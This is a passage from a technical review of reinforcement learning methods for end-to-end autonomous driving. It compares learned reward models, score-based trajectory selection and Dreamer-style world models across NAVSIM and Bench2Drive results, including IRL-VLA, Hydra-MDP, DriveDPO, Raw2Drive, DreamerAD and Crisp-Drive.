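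Two additions keep the policy close to its starting point. One is a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the policy. The other is the imitation loss from the first stage, which gives a total loss of

L = L_RL + w·L_IL.

The weight w turns out to matter a good deal.

### The results

Jiang and colleagues tested the policy before and after reinforcement learning on the first stage of navhard, which uses real camera images:

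| Score | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Ego progress | 83.9 | 96.2 |
| No at-fault collision | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| Drivable area compliance | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Time to collision | 97.1 | 96.2 |
| Driving direction compliance | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| History comfort | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| Extended comfort | 76.0 | 72.4 |

Lane keeping also fell slightly, and traffic light compliance barely changed. Progress is the only term that clearly improved.

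The policy's driving changed a lot, but its total score barely changed because more rule violations offset nearly all the benefit of its extra progress. A rough calculation using the average term scores in the EPDMS formula shows this. The weighted part rises from about 0.91 to 0.94, but the product of the four penalty terms falls from about 0.90 to 0.87, so the total rises only from 0.81 to 0.82. These totals are too high, because a product of averages is not the average of the products, but the change is close to the one reported.

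The half-point gain could also be due to chance. According to Cao and colleagues, navhard's first stage has 450 scenes, so two or three plans going from a score of zero to a perfect score would produce the same gain. The 12-point rise in progress is far too large to be chance, so the training clearly changed how the car drives, though it is much less clear that it improved the driving.

The result also depends on the imitation weight:

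| Imitation weight w | EPDMS | Collision term | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 74.4 | 98.3 | 83.9 |
| 1.0 | 73.9 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| 0.5 | 74.9 | 96.9 | 96.2 |
| 0.1 | 73.4 | 96.7 | 97.3 |

With two of the three weight settings, the policy scored lower than with imitation alone. All three settings raised progress by about the same amount and lowered the collision term. The team chose the best weight on the same benchmark it used for the final result, which tends to inflate that result.

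The paper gives no second-stage score for the policy trained with reinforcement learning, so the published results contain no evidence about recovery from drift.

The paper's comparison with other systems is also hard to rely on. It lists LTF, a standard camera-based baseline, at 23.1. Cao and colleagues measured 62.3 for LTF on the first stage and 25.1 for both stages combined. The 23.1 is probably a two-stage score, in which case it isn't comparable with 74.9.

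Jiang and colleagues also quote an EPDMS of 45.0, a combined score for both stages on a private test set, which took second place in a driving competition at CVPR 2025. Many of the same researchers had already reported 45.007 for their competition entry in May 2025. *DiffVLA* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes that entry as a diffusion planner guided by a vision-language model, trained without reinforcement learning. The 45.0 is most likely the imitation-trained system's score, so it shouldn't count as evidence for the reward model. DiffVLA's designers had also slowed its plans by 2% because they saw slightly more collisions at high speed, whereas reinforcement learning in IRL-VLA pushed the policy toward faster driving.

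### A sum where the benchmark multiplies

The benchmark's total score, EPDMS, multiplies the penalty terms, whereas IRL-VLA's reward model takes a weighted sum of all eight predicted scores. A collision therefore lowers a plan's reward only by the weight of one term.

Suppose the eight terms have equal weights and the reward model predicts every term perfectly. The last column uses the EPDMS formula without extended comfort.

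| Plan | Weighted sum | With penalties multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks no rule, makes full progress | 1 | 1 |
| Collides, otherwise perfect | 0.875 | 0 |
| Breaks no rule, makes no progress | 0.875 | 0.64 |
| Breaks no rule, makes half the progress, fails history comfort | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Under the sum, a collision gets the same reward as standing still, and a higher reward than a slow, slightly jerky drive without a collision. A real collision would usually fail the time-to-collision check as well, which lowers the sum to 0.75, still a high reward for a crash.

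Equal weights are an assumption, because Jiang and colleagues don't state the weights they used for the four penalty terms. They say their weights follow the definition of EPDMS, but that definition gives weights only to the terms it averages, not to the penalties. Giving each penalty term more weight than all the averaged terms together would solve the problem, because no plan could then make up for a violation by driving faster. Multiplying the predicted penalties, as the benchmark does, would be even simpler.

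The results fit this explanation, since progress rose and the collision term fell. They don't prove it, because this trade-off also slightly raised the true EPDMS, which is a multiplied score. Comparing a reward model that uses a sum with one that uses a product would settle the question, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

### Is this simulator-free, closed-loop, inverse reinforcement learning?

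IRL-VLA describes its method as closed-loop reinforcement learning that needs no simulator during training and gets its reward from inverse reinforcement learning. Each part of that description needs some correction.

The PPO stage runs without a simulator, but NAVSIM's simulator produced every label used to train the reward model, and it needs exact vehicle positions and a detailed map. The method moves the simulation to an earlier stage. Applying it to a new kind of scene would require either new labels or relying on the reward model to generalise.

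The training isn't strictly closed-loop either, because the policy plans from recorded images throughout. If other vehicles react to a plan in NAVSIM's simulation, their reaction affects the policy only through the predicted score.

The paper's algorithm box suggests a more ambitious method, closed-loop training inside a world model. At each time step, it samples an action, draws the next state from a transition model, and continues from there. But the paper gives no architecture, training data or loss for this transition model, and the box doesn't list it among its inputs. In the paper's formula for the reinforcement learning loss, the steps are the refinement steps of the diffusion process, which all happen before the car moves.

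The remaining problem is a contextual bandit, with one decision per scene. The learner receives a situation, picks one option, gets a reward, and moves on to an unrelated situation. Varying the car's starting position in the simulator might have given the policy some practice at recovering from mistakes, but the paper describes no camera images for the altered positions.

Inverse reinforcement learning normally means inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour, such that the expert's choices score well under it. IRL-VLA instead uses ordinary supervised learning to train a network to reproduce the scores that a known formula assigns to trajectories. Yang and colleagues accordingly classify it as a learned reward model trained on labels derived from EPDMS.

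Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle learn unwritten preferences of human drivers, such as leaving a gap for a car waiting at a side road. But a network trained to predict NAVSIM's scores can at best match NAVSIM's rules. In practice it will be a little worse, and a policy may learn to exploit its errors. Jiang and colleagues do not report how accurate the reward model is on trajectories it was not trained on.

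### Using the score directly

If the reward model is an approximate copy of NAVSIM's scorer, the obvious alternative is to use the scorer itself. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this in *ReCogDrive*, two months before IRL-VLA appeared. Their policy has a similar design, with an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that reads the front camera, followed by a diffusion planner. They first trained the vision-language model on about 3.1 million questions and answers, mostly about driving, then froze it and trained the planner by imitation.

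During reinforcement learning, the planner samples a group of trajectories for each recorded scene. NAVSIM simulates each one and returns its PDMS, the version 1 score. The algorithm turns these scores into advantages as GRPO does, and an imitation term again limits how far the policy drifts.

On the navtest split, this raised PDMS from 86.8 to 89.6. Drivable area compliance rose from 95.1 to 97.8, progress from 81.1 to 83.5 and time to collision from 94.3 to 95.2, while the collision term barely changed, from 98.3 to 98.2. ReCogDrive's planner made more progress without the safety losses seen in IRL-VLA.

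The two systems use different policies and were tested on different scenes with different scoring formulas, so the difference in their results cannot all be credited to the exact score. Neither team trained the same policy once with the real score and once with a learned copy, which would measure how much performance is lost by using the copy.

ReCogDrive was also sensitive to the weight of its imitation term. It scored 89.6 with a weight of 0.01 and 88.6 with 0.1. With 0.001, training collapsed and the score fell to 85.9, lower than before reinforcement learning. IRL-VLA's dependence on its imitation weight is therefore not specific to learned rewards. A policy that optimises NAVSIM's score seems to need some imitation of human driving even when the score is exact.

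Li and colleagues say they used NAVSIM's non-reactive simulator because a fully interactive one is hard to build, and that training in a fully closed loop remains an open challenge. Their policy, like IRL-VLA's, makes one decision per scene.

### Scorers that choose among fixed plans

Learned scoring of trajectories is older than IRL-VLA, and its best-supported use is a different one, scoring candidate plans while the car is driving. A car on the road can't apply NAVSIM's rules to those plans because it doesn't know exactly where everything is, but a network can predict the scores from camera images.

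Hydra-MDP, which won the NAVSIM challenge in 2024, works this way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, took 700,000 human trajectories and grouped them into a fixed menu of up to 8,192 typical ones. Before training, they simulated every trajectory on the menu in every training scene and stored the results. The network then learned to predict, from cameras and lidar, how each trajectory would do on each term. When it drives, it picks the trajectory with the highest value of

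w₁·log(imitation) + w₂·log(NC) + w₃·log(DAC) + w₄·log(5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP).

Adding the logarithms of the scores is equivalent to multiplying the scores, so this formula keeps the multiplicative structure of PDMS, which IRL-VLA's sum loses. As the predicted NC approaches zero, its logarithm approaches minus infinity, and no progress score can compensate. The weights account for the network predicting some terms better than others.

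The experiments behind Hydra-MDP support two of its design choices. One is to predict each term separately:

| What the network learns, with a menu of 8,192 | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 80.9 |
| Imitation plus the total score | 80.2 |
| Imitation plus separate terms | 83.0 |
| The same, with tuned weights | 85.7 |
| The same, with progress as an extra term | 86.5 |

Learning the total score directly did slightly worse than learning no scores. Li and colleagues attribute this to the total's irregular distribution. Multiplying pass-or-fail terms produces many zeros and a cluster of high values, which is hard for a network to fit.

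Alternatively, a model can learn to score plans instead of applying rules to what the car perceives. With 4,096 candidate plans, filtering them by rules applied to the network's own detections raised the driving score from 79.7 to 79.9, while learned scoring heads raised it to 82.6. Detection errors evidently remove much of the benefit of exact rules.

*DriveDPO* uses the same kind of menu but trains the policy differently. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, point out that Hydra-MDP's heads score each trajectory in isolation, and that nothing in the loss makes the trajectories compete. They turn the stored scores into a target probability for each trajectory on the menu. With the weights they chose, it works out as

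target probability ∝ (similarity to the human's trajectory)^0.1 × PDMS.

A trajectory that collides gets a target of zero. If two trajectories are equally safe, one that is ten times as similar to the human's is about 1.26 times as likely. Given the same information, the same network scored 88.8 when trained on this target and 87.3 when trained to regress each score separately.

A second round of training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language models that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. The policy samples 1,024 trajectories, and the one with the highest target becomes the preferred example. The rejected example is the trajectory closest to the human's among those with a PDMS below 0.3, in other words a plan that looks human but is dangerous. The loss is

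−log σ( β·[ log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ] ),

where π is the policy being trained, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and β sets the strength. The loss falls as the preferred plan becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference. This took the score from 88.8 to 90.0. Simply pairing the best plan with the worst reached only 89.3, presumably because telling a good plan from a terrible one is too easy to teach the policy much.

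IRL-VLA's weighted sum may have added to its collisions, but an ablation in DriveDPO suggests it wasn't the only cause. Shang and colleagues trained a version on PDMS alone, without the term that rewards similarity to human driving. Compared with the combined target, progress rose from 84.0 to 85.9, and the collision term fell from 97.9 to 95.3. IRL-VLA showed the same pattern, but DriveDPO's reward was exact and its penalties were multiplied. A likely reason is that the fastest plan that still counts as safe often passes close to a collision, so a small perception error causes a crash. Human drivers leave a margin, and the similarity term restores it.

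High NAVSIM scores from this kind of training also don't guarantee good interactive driving. Shang and colleagues trained and tested their method on Bench2Drive too, where it completed 31% of the routes without fault. SimLingo, the imitation-trained VLA that CLEAR builds on, completed 67%. SimLingo had a larger model and far more expert driving to learn from, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. It does show that a method can lead on single plans and still trail far behind in a test where each decision affects what the car faces next.

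More recent work keeps the scores but uses them for different purposes. In IRL-VLA's comparison, the best version of GTRS, a successor to Hydra-MDP, has an EPDMS of 74.3, almost the same as IRL-VLA's 74.9. But GTRS drives cautiously, with a collision term of 98.9 and progress of 76.1, while IRL-VLA drives more aggressively. ZTRS, which trains its scorer without imitation, is even more cautious than GTRS. On the March 2026 navhard leaderboard that Cao and colleagues reproduce, its first-stage progress is 66.6 and its collision term is 98.8. Its two-stage total is 48.1, below the 54.5 of the best camera-based entry.

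*Drive-JEPA* (2026) uses the stored scores only during training. For each scene, it selects several high-scoring trajectories from the menu and trains the planner to propose similar plans, instead of the single plan the human followed. Without these extra targets, the planner's proposals bunched together. Selecting the targets requires no learned copy of the score.

### When a learned scorer saves computation

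NAVSIM's scorer takes little compute because it never renders an image. For each candidate in Drive-JEPA's menu, a controller turns eight waypoints into a path of 41 points, and the scorer then uses rules to check that path against boxes and map lines. Yang and colleagues say that rule-based rewards in general take little compute and are easy to reproduce.

NAVSIM's simulations take little enough compute that academic teams run hundreds of millions of them as a preparatory step. Its training set has about 103,000 samples, so scoring a menu of 8,192 trajectories in each takes roughly 840 million simulations. By contrast, CLEAR's six-day run in CARLA collected 100 million samples on 40 GPUs. Each CARLA sample is a single moment of driving with a rendered image, while each NAVSIM simulation covers four seconds without rendering any images.

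A reward model has to process images from several cameras before it can score anything. It can reuse the resulting feature map for every plan in the same scene, so each additional plan takes little compute. But training it first requires running the simulator to create labels. IRL-VLA justifies its reward model on the grounds that sensor rendering and physics simulation take a lot of compute, but it reports no timings, and NAVSIM's scorer does no rendering and very little physics. For a few dozen plans per scene, either scorer probably takes little compute compared with running a large VLA, so replacing the simulator's scorer with a learned copy saves little or nothing in this setting.

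The case for a learned reward model is stronger where the scoring rules can't run. The rules need labelled vehicles and a detailed map, which most recorded driving lacks. A company could label a small part of its recordings, train a reward model on that part, and use it to score plans on the rest. This would save annotation more than computation. Jiang and colleagues say their reward model can scale to large amounts of real-world data, but they trained it only on NAVSIM, where every scene already has labels. Shang and colleagues list dependence on such labels as a limitation of their method.

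A learned scorer also makes sense when the true score is slow to compute, as for a long interactive drive with rendered images, or has no formula, as for human judgements of whether a lane change felt natural. Yang and colleagues list several systems that learn from such human feedback. Extended comfort, which takes two simulations per scene, might have been a modest example of a slower score, but it is the only term that IRL-VLA's reward model leaves out.

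A scorer that picks among plans while the car is driving has a further limit, which *DriveFoundry* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, expresses as a formula. The loss from a decision is the value of the best possible plan minus the value of the chosen one, and it splits into two parts:

loss = (best possible − best candidate) + (best candidate − chosen candidate).

Better scoring reduces only the second part. If none of the candidate plans brakes in time, even the most accurate scorer can only select one that crashes. Reducing the first part requires a policy that proposes better plans, and reinforcement learning is meant to train one.

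Xiaomi's system, published in November 2026, combines a learned scorer with fixed rules. A separate module first removes every plan that fails the rules. The system then ranks the remaining plans by a combination of rule-based rewards and a learned estimate of how the drive will turn out. A plan that fails a hard rule therefore can't be chosen because it makes more progress, and the learned estimate is only needed to compare plans that the rules allow.

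## Can a policy learn by imagining inside a latent world model?

Unlike a reward model, a latent world model gives the policy a next situation to act on. Policies can learn to drive this way. Raw2Drive, a camera-based policy trained partly inside such a model, completed 50% of Bench2Drive's routes without fault, compared with 35% for the best imitation-trained policy in the same comparison. But its world model learned from driving in CARLA, so training still needed the full simulator. Other systems avoid CARLA by fitting their world models to real recordings, but their policies make only one decision per scene.

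### The Dreamer recipe

Most of this work borrows from Dreamer, a general-purpose algorithm. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes its third version, which outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, from robot control to Minecraft, using the same settings for all of them.

Dreamer's world model compresses each camera image xₜ into a short code zₜ. It also keeps a memory hₜ, which summarises everything up to that point, including the actions a. The memory and the code together form the latent state sₜ. Three networks do the main work:

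- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- code computed with the image: zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ)
- code predicted without the image: ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)

Once p predicts the code well from the memory alone, the model can predict future steps without a new image at each one. Other networks use the latent state to predict the reward rₜ and the probability cₜ that the episode continues, and to reconstruct the image. The reconstruction is used only in training, to make the code keep the content of the scene.

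The world model minimises

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1·L_rep.

L_pred is the error in the predicted image, reward and continuation. The other two terms both use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to measure the gap between q and p. L_dyn adjusts p so its predictions match the codes. L_rep adjusts the codes so they are easier to predict, and it has a tenth of the weight because a perfectly predictable code could carry no information. Both terms stop affecting training once the gap is small enough.

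The policy then trains on predicted states, a process researchers call imagination. Dreamer encodes a moment from its stored experience, and the policy (the "actor") chooses an action. The memory network updates hₜ, p predicts the next code, other networks predict the reward and the continuation probability, and the actor chooses again. The rollout stops after 16 steps, and the value function (the "critic") estimates the return from later steps.

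Dreamer combines the predicted rewards and the critic's estimates into one return, working backwards from the end. With rₜ as the reward that follows the action at step t, and vₜ₊₁ as the critic's value for the state it leads to,

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ·[ (1 − λ)·vₜ₊₁ + λ·Rₜ₊₁ ],

and the return at the final state is simply the critic's value there. The number λ sets how far to rely on the rest of the rollout instead of on the critic.

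Here is a three-step rollout with invented figures. A car approaches a stopped lorry, γ is 0.997 and λ is 0.95.

| Step | Imagined action | Predicted reward | Chance of continuing | Critic's value of the next state | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold speed | 1 | 1.0 | 6 | 1.92 |
| 2 | Hold speed | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Brake hard | −2 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.50 |

The calculation starts with the last row, which is −2 + 0.997 × 0.5 × 3 = −0.50. The middle row is then 1 + 0.997 × 0.9 × (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × −0.50) = 0.66, and the same method gives 1.92 for the top row. If the critic had valued the starting state at 7, the advantage of holding speed would be 1.92 − 7, or about −5.1. Training would then make that action less likely in that state and lower the critic's estimate towards 1.92. The policy would learn to slow down earlier without a simulator having to render the lorry.

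The actor's objective, which training maximises, is

Σₜ [ (Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S) · log π(aₜ | sₜ) + η·H ].

S is the spread of returns in the batch, which keeps updates similar in size across tasks. H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, and a small weight η on H keeps the policy exploring.

With γ at 0.997, the first sixteen steps carry only about 5% of the total weight in the discounted sum of future rewards. The critic has to estimate the rest, so the method depends on a good critic as well as a good world model.

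Learning in imagination also depends on an environment. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version of Dreamer, describes a cycle of fitting the world model to past experience, training the actor and critic in imagination, and running the actor in the environment to collect more experience. As the policy changes, it gets into new situations, and the last step gives the world model data from them, much as DAgger does for an imitator. Dreamer therefore reduces the number of steps in the real environment or simulator, but it doesn't eliminate them.

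### From exact positions to camera images

MILE (2022) was an early use of a latent world model for driving. It learned a world model and a policy together from an expert's recorded drives in CARLA, and it could carry out short manoeuvres using only predicted states. It was trained without a reward, so it was still imitation learning.

Think2Drive (2024) used the full Dreamer recipe, combining reinforcement learning in imagination with repeated data collection in CARLA. Its input was masks, which are bird's-eye maps drawn from the simulator's exact positions, rather than camera images. It was the first reinforcement learning system to handle CARLA's harder second generation of scenarios. On Bench2Drive, it has a driving score of 91.9 and completes 85% of routes without fault.

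A policy that needs exact positions can serve as a privileged teacher, but it can't drive a real car. In *Raw2Drive*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) set out to train a camera-based policy the same way. They cite an earlier attempt at reinforcement learning from camera images without a world model, which took about 50 million steps and 57 days to master four basic driving tasks. Learning a world model directly from several video streams is also hard, because most of what changes between frames, such as clouds and shadows, is irrelevant to driving.

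Raw2Drive therefore trains two world models. The privileged one comes first. It is much like DreamerV3, takes 43 layers of masks as input, and trains a privileged policy that chooses among 39 combinations of steering, throttle and brake. The second world model takes images from several cameras plus motion sensor readings. Instead of reconstructing video, it reconstructs the masks, and an extra loss pulls its internal state towards that of the privileged model at every step:

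L_align = 10·MSE(e, ê) + 10·KL(s, ŝ) + 5·MSE(h, ĥ).

Here e is the encoder's features in each cell of the bird's-eye grid, s is the code, and h is the memory. Hats mark the camera model's versions, and MSE is the mean squared error.

The codes are sampled at random, so the two models could predict different futures by chance. For example, a lorry might pull out in one and wait in the other. Yang and colleagues therefore sample the code once, from the camera model, and feed it to both models.

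Rewards are also very hard for a network to learn to predict from images, because they can differ sharply between nearly identical frames. In one of the paper's examples, a car leaving a parking space applies the same steering in two such frames, and receives −100 in one for a collision and +10 in the other for merging successfully. The camera model therefore doesn't predict rewards. During imagination, the privileged model runs alongside it with the same actions and supplies the reward and the continuation signal.

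The ablations used ten Bench2Drive routes and three repetitions:

| Version | Driving score | Routes without fault, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.5 | 7.5 |
| Camera model also predicts the reward | 46.6 | 3.4 |
| Camera model predicts reward and continuation | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Alignment of encoder features only | 36.4 | 2.4 |
| Alignment of encoder features and memory | 38.3 | 2.8 |
| No alignment | 0.0 | 0.0 |
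| Privileged policy, without further training in the camera model | 58.4 | 5.6 |

The system doesn't work at all without alignment, so the camera model is useful only because of the privileged one. The last row is the most direct evidence about imagination. Because the two models' states are so similar, the privileged policy can drive on the camera model's states without further training, and it scores 58.4. Training in imagination then adds 25 points. Some of this gain may not be due to reinforcement learning, since the training also pushes the camera policy to copy the privileged policy's choices.

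On the full benchmark, Raw2Drive scored 71.4 and completed 50.2% of routes without fault. DriveTransformer, the imitation-trained policy with the most fault-free routes, scored 63.5 and completed 35.0% without fault. SimLingo and CLEAR score far higher, but they build on base models already trained on images and text.

Raw2Drive scored 50% and Think2Drive 85%, which suggests how much a policy loses when it has to work from cameras. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the masks include vehicles hidden from the cameras, and the camera model reconstructs those areas poorly. The gap is even larger on CARLA's official long routes, where Raw2Drive scored about 4 on both sets and Think2Drive scored 44 and 57. Yang and colleagues consider these routes a poor measure because the routes begin with a difficult exit from a parking space, where a crash can end the test, but Think2Drive's privileged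 policy gets through.

Imagination saves a lot of computation per step. The camera encoder takes about 600 milliseconds per frame, while the world model and the policy take about 2 milliseconds each. An imagined step skips the encoder, so it takes around a hundredth of the time of a step that starts from images, even with the privileged model running alongside. These timings are for single inputs and would change with batching, but the ratio is large enough to matter.

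Training took 64 H800 GPU-days in total. Both stages collect their data by driving in CARLA, on 1,000 routes in varied weather, and the second stage needs rendered camera images, so Raw2Drive still depends on the simulator, though it uses it more efficiently. The experiments don't include a version that trains the same camera policy directly in CARLA, so they don't show how many simulator steps the world model saves.

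### Imagination from real recordings

A world model trained only on real driving would remove the need for CARLA. *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, March 2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker Changan, comes closest to this. It starts from Epona, a video world model trained on two public collections of real drives, nuPlan and nuScenes, and adapts it to NAVSIM's scenes.

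Epona, a diffusion model, takes 100 refinement steps and about two seconds to produce the features of the next frame. A four-second plan at two frames a second needs eight frames, or about 16 seconds of computation. Reinforcement learning compares many plans for each scene, so this is far too slow.

The remedy is a technique that Yang and colleagues call shortcut forcing. A model of this kind learns a velocity, meaning the direction and rate at which to move from the noise x₀ towards the clean features x₁. The original network is only accurate for small steps, and a single large one gives a blurred result. Shortcut forcing tells the network how large a step d to take and trains it on the target

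- x₁ − x₀, if d is the smallest step
- ½(v₁ + v₂), if d is larger, where v₁ and v₂ are the network's own velocities for two steps of half the size.

Suppose a feature starts at 0, and the network outputs a velocity of 4 for the first half of the path and 2 for the second. Two half-steps take the feature to 4 × ½ + 2 × ½ = 3. The network then learns to output a velocity of 3 for a single step over the whole path. It learns half-steps from pairs of quarter-steps in the same way, and so on down to the smallest steps, so training carries the accuracy of the small steps over to the large one.

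With one refinement step per frame, predicting a frame takes 0.03 seconds and predicting eight takes about a quarter of a second. Adding steps barely changed the policy's final driving score, which was 87.7 with one step per frame, 87.8 with four and 87.7 with 16. Training doesn't require turning the predicted features into images, and the system does so only when someone wants to inspect them.

A separate network derives the reward from these features. For each scene, Yang and colleagues ran 256 ready-made trajectories through NAVSIM's rule-based scorer and recorded eight of the EPDMS terms at every half-second up to four seconds. The network learned to predict these scores from the imagined features. A plan that leaves the road after three seconds therefore scores well at the early checkpoints and badly at the last two, which shows where the plan went wrong.

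Like Hydra-MDP, the system combines the terms through logarithms, which keeps the benchmark's multiplied penalties, so extra progress can't make up for a collision.

The third component limits exploration, because a world model fitted to mostly good driving may predict wrongly what follows a wild swerve. Yang and colleagues use 256 trajectories that all end within 10 metres lengthwise and 5 metres sideways of the human driver's final position, and within 20 degrees of the final heading. The policy explores by sampling from these ready-made trajectories, favouring those close to its own plan, rather than by adding random noise to the plan, so every option it tries is smooth and drivable. GRPO then shifts the policy towards the better-scoring trajectories, while an imitation term keeps it near human driving.

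| Version | EPDMS |
|---|---|
| Epona, before reinforcement learning | 85.1 |
| World model without shortcut forcing | 86.4 |
| Without the half-second rewards | 87.0 |
| Exploration by random noise on the planned points | 86.6 |
| Exploration by random noise in the diffusion process | 87.0 |
| Reward network trained on 20% of its data | 87.5 |
| Full DreamerAD | 87.7 |

Every version with reinforcement learning beats the starting point, and the differences among these versions are small. In the full system, the collision term rose from 97.1 to 98.0 and drivable area compliance from 95.7 to 97.2, while progress fell from 88.6 to 87.8. IRL-VLA's scores moved in the opposite direction. The multiplied reward may explain this contrast, though the two systems also differ in many other ways.

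In DreamerAD, the policy plans once, from recorded images, and the world model predicts what happens along that plan. The policy never receives the predicted state or makes a second decision, so DreamerAD leaves out a central part of the Dreamer method and, like IRL-VLA, is not closed-loop training in the strict sense. The world model works as part of the reward model, which predicts the future before scoring it.

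NAVSIM's scorer produced the labels and could have scored the policy's plans itself, so it is unclear what the prediction adds, and Yang and colleagues don't test this. On version 1 of the benchmark, DreamerAD scores 88.7, slightly below ReCogDrive, which trained on the exact score but also has a much larger model. The stronger argument for DreamerAD is that training with a fifth of the reward data kept 2.4 of the 2.6 points gained. If that holds outside NAVSIM, it strengthens the case for learned rewards where only some recordings have labels.

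Reinforcement learning took 8 hours on 32 H20 GPUs. Adapting Epona took about a day, shortcut forcing three days and the reward network a week. Reinforcement learning therefore used about 3% of the roughly 360 GPU-days, a total that excludes Epona's original training.

*Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes CoPhy, a system that makes the imagined future easier to check by training a world model whose predictions can be decoded into bird's-eye maps of roads and vehicles. Simple rules compute most of the reward from these maps, using checks such as whether the car's outline overlaps another vehicle and whether it stays on the road. A second reward measures how well the plan fits a description of the scene from a vision-language model.

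CoPhy's map-based reward is a weighted sum that gives collisions and road departures a weight of 1 each, progress and time to collision 0.4 each, and comfort 0.2. A collision therefore lowers the reward by as much as the last three terms combined can raise it. Reinforcement learning with both rewards raised PDMS from 88.9 to 91.4 and improved progress and the collision term. This fits the suspicion that IRL-VLA's problems came partly from its weights.

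CoPhy also shows that imagining the future step by step adds little when the policy decides only once. Predicting four seconds ahead in a single jump gave a PDMS of 90.8, while using two steps gave 91.4. Four steps scored slightly lower than two, at 91.2, probably because errors add up.

### A world model that only shapes the representation

In some systems described as using a world model, the policy doesn't practise inside it. *WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead author as DreamerAD, uses the world model as an additional training task. While the policy learns by imitation, an extra network predicts the next moment's features from the current features and the planned trajectory. The squared error between the predicted and real features is added to the loss. To reduce this error, the image encoder has to learn what moves and how, which helps planning and requires no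 labels.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and doesn't use these predictions, even to compute the reward. The policy samples several trajectories around its plan, and each point on them gets a reward of −1 if the car's bounding box overlaps another vehicle's, and 0 otherwise.

The training still helped. On nuScenes, the share of plans that collide fell from 0.15% to 0.05%, while the average distance from the human's path barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48 metres. On NAVSIM, PDMS rose from 87.0 to 87.8. These gains are evidence that training with a simple collision check on recorded scenes helps, but they don't show whether a policy can learn in imagination.

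*WPT* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the world model a role between these two. A large teacher policy proposes several trajectories, and a reward model compares them against the future predicted by the world model and picks one. A small student then learns to match the teacher and its choices, so it learns from the predictions without ever acting inside them. After training, the world model and teacher are discarded, and the student runs up to 4.9 times as fast.

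### What 100,000 imagined episodes left undone

*Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) returns to the original method, in which the policy acts at every imagined step, and then continues training in CARLA. It fits a Dreamer-style world model to Bench2Drive's recorded drives and freezes it. The model keeps separate memories for the car and its surroundings, corrects each prediction against the previous five, and uses labels based on distance and time to collision to learn which other road users matter.

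The policy first trains with PPO on 100,000 imagined episodes. Each lasts three seconds (six steps), for a total of about 83 hours of imagined driving. The reward weights vary between episodes, and the policy receives them as input, so one network can drive in several styles. At its most aggressive setting, it scores 75 for overtaking and 45 for giving way. At its most cautious, it scores 45 for overtaking and 65 for giving way.

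The next stage takes place in CARLA. The policy drives six times for each combination of scenario and style, and GRPO compares the returns of the six drives.

| Training | Driving score | Routes without fault |
|---|---|---|
| PPO in imagination | 65.1 | 49.1% |
| The same with more PPO | 67.8 | 51.1% |
| PPO on the return of whole drives | 73.3 | 55.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty for leaving the starting policy | 80.5 | 60.2% |
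| Full GRPO in CARLA | 84.1 | 63.2% |

After training only in imagination, the policy failed on half of the routes. The training stage in CARLA raised its driving score by 19 points and its success rate by 14 percentage points. More PPO updates added less than 3 points, so the policy did not simply need more training.

It is less clear how much of the 19 points comes from the simulator, because the algorithm changed along with the environment. Running GRPO on imagined drives would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include this. The starting figure is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's experiments, in which PPO scored 65.2 with a basic world model and 73.1 or 75.4 with just one of the two improvements described above. If the complete world model does at least as well, the CARLA stage added at most 9 points. With the basic world model, GRPO raised the score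 by 13 points, from 65.2 to 78.6. On any of these readings, the policy still had a good deal to learn in CARLA after training in imagination.

Three seconds may also be too short. Han and colleagues varied the length of the imagined episodes:

| Imagined time | Driving score | Routes without fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 77.1 | 60.2% |
| 3 seconds | 84.1 | 63.2% |
| 4.5 seconds | 88.4 | 66.3% |
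| 6 seconds | 86.2 | 65.6% |

They settled on three-second episodes to save computation, since 4.5-second episodes take about twice as long to run. Longer episodes help because many mistakes, such as pulling out in front of a faster car, take several seconds to have consequences. Beyond 4.5 seconds, growing prediction errors seem to outweigh this benefit.

### Where the world models got their data

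Whether any of these methods replaces a full simulator depends largely on what the world model learned from.

| System | Data for the world model | Reward for the policy | Does the policy act again on predicted states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think2Drive | Its own driving in CARLA | Predicted by the world model | Yes |
| Raw2Drive | Its own driving in CARLA, in both stages | Predicted by the privileged world model | Yes |
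| Crisp-Drive | Recorded drives in CARLA | Predicted by the world model, then computed in CARLA | Yes |
| DreamerAD | Real recordings from nuPlan, nuScenes and NAVSIM | A network trained on NAVSIM's scores | No |
| CoPhy | Real recordings from NAVSIM, with labelled maps | Mostly rules applied to predicted maps | No |
| WorldRFT | Real recordings from nuScenes and NAVSIM | A collision check on boxes | No |

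Crisp-Drive's recordings also depend on a simulator, even though they look like a fixed dataset. CARLA rendered them, and the driver was Think2Drive, which had learned to drive in CARLA.

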